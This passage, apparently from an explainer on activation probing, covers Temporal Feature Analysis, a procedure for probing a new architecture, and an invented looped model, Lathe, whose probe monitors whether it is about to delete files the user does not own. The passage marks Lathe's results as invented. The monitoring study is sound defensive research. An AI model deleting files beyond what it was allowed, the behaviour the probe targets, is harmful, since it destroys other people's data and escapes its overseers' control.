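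Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part:

x_t = x_predictable,t + x_new,t

An attention layer estimates the predictable part of the activations, and sparse features describe the rest. Together they reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations about as well as standard autoencoders did. The predictable part grouped the words of a story by event and separated the user's words from the assistant's, while the standard autoencoders' features mostly grouped similar words.

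There is less evidence that the model uses the predictable part. In one test, Gemma read a long random walk through a network of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the next prediction as expected for four of the nine words, while standard features gave no such control. The method also assumes that the new parts are independent from token to token. It worked less well about four-fifths of the way through Llama's layers, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard autoencoders may suit such deep layers better.

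A probe that applies the same weights to every token also depends on the model encoding concepts the same way throughout the text. If later activations contain more concepts, a direction that separates one concept cleanly at token 50 may respond to several at token 5,000. This could add to the dilution that Kramár and colleagues found, although *Priors in Time* did not test probes.

### A procedure for a new architecture

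These failures suggest a procedure for taking a probing method to a network that nobody has probed before:

1. Define the label with a program or a written rule, and list other labels that would agree with it on the training data.
2. Find the reading position by comparing layers and tokens on validation data. If the network repeats its layers, compare the repetitions too.
3. Build negative examples that match the positive ones in everything but the concept, and include cases where the competing labels disagree.
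4. Write down which results will count as failure before running the final tests.
5. Run the controls, using the raw input, an untrained network, shuffled labels and simple word counts.
6. Intervene on the activations, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.
7. Test the frozen probe under the shifts it will meet in use, alongside a retrained one.

Setting the failure threshold early matters because a researcher can try many probes and report the best. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starts and used validation data to choose among them. Choosing among the starts typically lowered the weighted test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while choosing a better design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. Using the test set to make either choice would make the final score too optimistic.

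### An invented example: the looped model Lathe

Lathe is an invented language model, and its results below are invented too. It runs the same 12 layers four times for each token, and each pass is called a loop. A company wants a probe that detects when Lathe is about to delete a file that doesn't belong to the user.

For the labels, a program writes lists of files and accounts and works out who owns each file. Ordinary logs would make poor training data, because users mostly ask Lathe to delete their own files. The label "the user owns this file" would then nearly always agree with "the instructions call for deletion". The company therefore uses two opposite instructions:

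| Instruction | Owner | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the user's files | User | Delete |
| Delete only the user's files | Someone else | Keep |
| Delete only other people's files | User | Keep |
| Delete only other people's files | Someone else | Delete |

Each positive example has a matching negative that differs only in one entry of the account list. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows why such pairs help in a real looped model, Ouro-RLTT, which runs 48 layers four times. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. But on 1,164 further questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well, so the probe might have been detecting hard questions. When Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers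 to the same question, the probe still scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

Lathe has 12 × 4 = 48 places to probe at the last token of the prompt. The company trains a probe at each and also tests it on the other loops. Testing transfer only one way between loops could mislead. In Ouro, probes that ranked finished answers lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy when Kirin moved them from the first loop to the last, which could suggest that the two loops encode the signal differently. But probes trained on the last loop were nearly as accurate on the first loop as probes trained there. The first loop probably held the same signal more weakly, which made the signal's direction harder to estimate there.

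The company also can't assume that the last loop is the best one to probe. Scores rose over the loops in Kirin's study but declined slowly in *Loop as a Bridge* (2026). *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that what could be read from the looped model Huginn-3.5B depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Agreement between late loops may also mean little. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once a loop stops changing the activations, measurements of later loops must agree and reveal nothing about how the network reached that state. The company therefore also measures how much the activations change from loop to loop.

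The intervention copies activations between matching examples, one loop at a time. It includes activations at the account list's tokens, since later loops could otherwise recover the original owner from them. If the copied activations encode ownership, Lathe should switch from deleting to keeping under one instruction and from keeping to deleting under the other. A direction that only favours deletion would push both cases the same way. Jayabahu acknowledges that his steering experiments could not make this distinction.

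The company also tests the probe on much longer file lists and with six loops instead of four. The six-loop test is useful because, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), many looped models settle into a steady cycle, but unstable ones drift when they run for more loops than in training. For the long lists, the company sets the alarm threshold to allow 1% false alarms, which requires about 300 harmless examples by Gao's formula.

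| Test | Counts as failure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new lists of the usual length | Below 0.95 under either instruction | 0.98 and 0.97 |
| Best AUROC among the controls | Above 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Actions that switch after copying | Below 50% under either instruction | 64% and 59%, against 5% for random changes |
| AUROC with six loops | Below 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Detection on long lists | Below 80% at 1% false alarms | 41% |

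The company can report that Lathe represents ownership and uses that representation on lists of the usual length, but the monitor failed its test on long lists. A retrained probe detects 88% of the long cases, so the information is still readable and the problem is in the frozen probe. Before using the retrained probe, the company needs to test it on a new set of long lists, because it changed the probe in response to the result on the old set.
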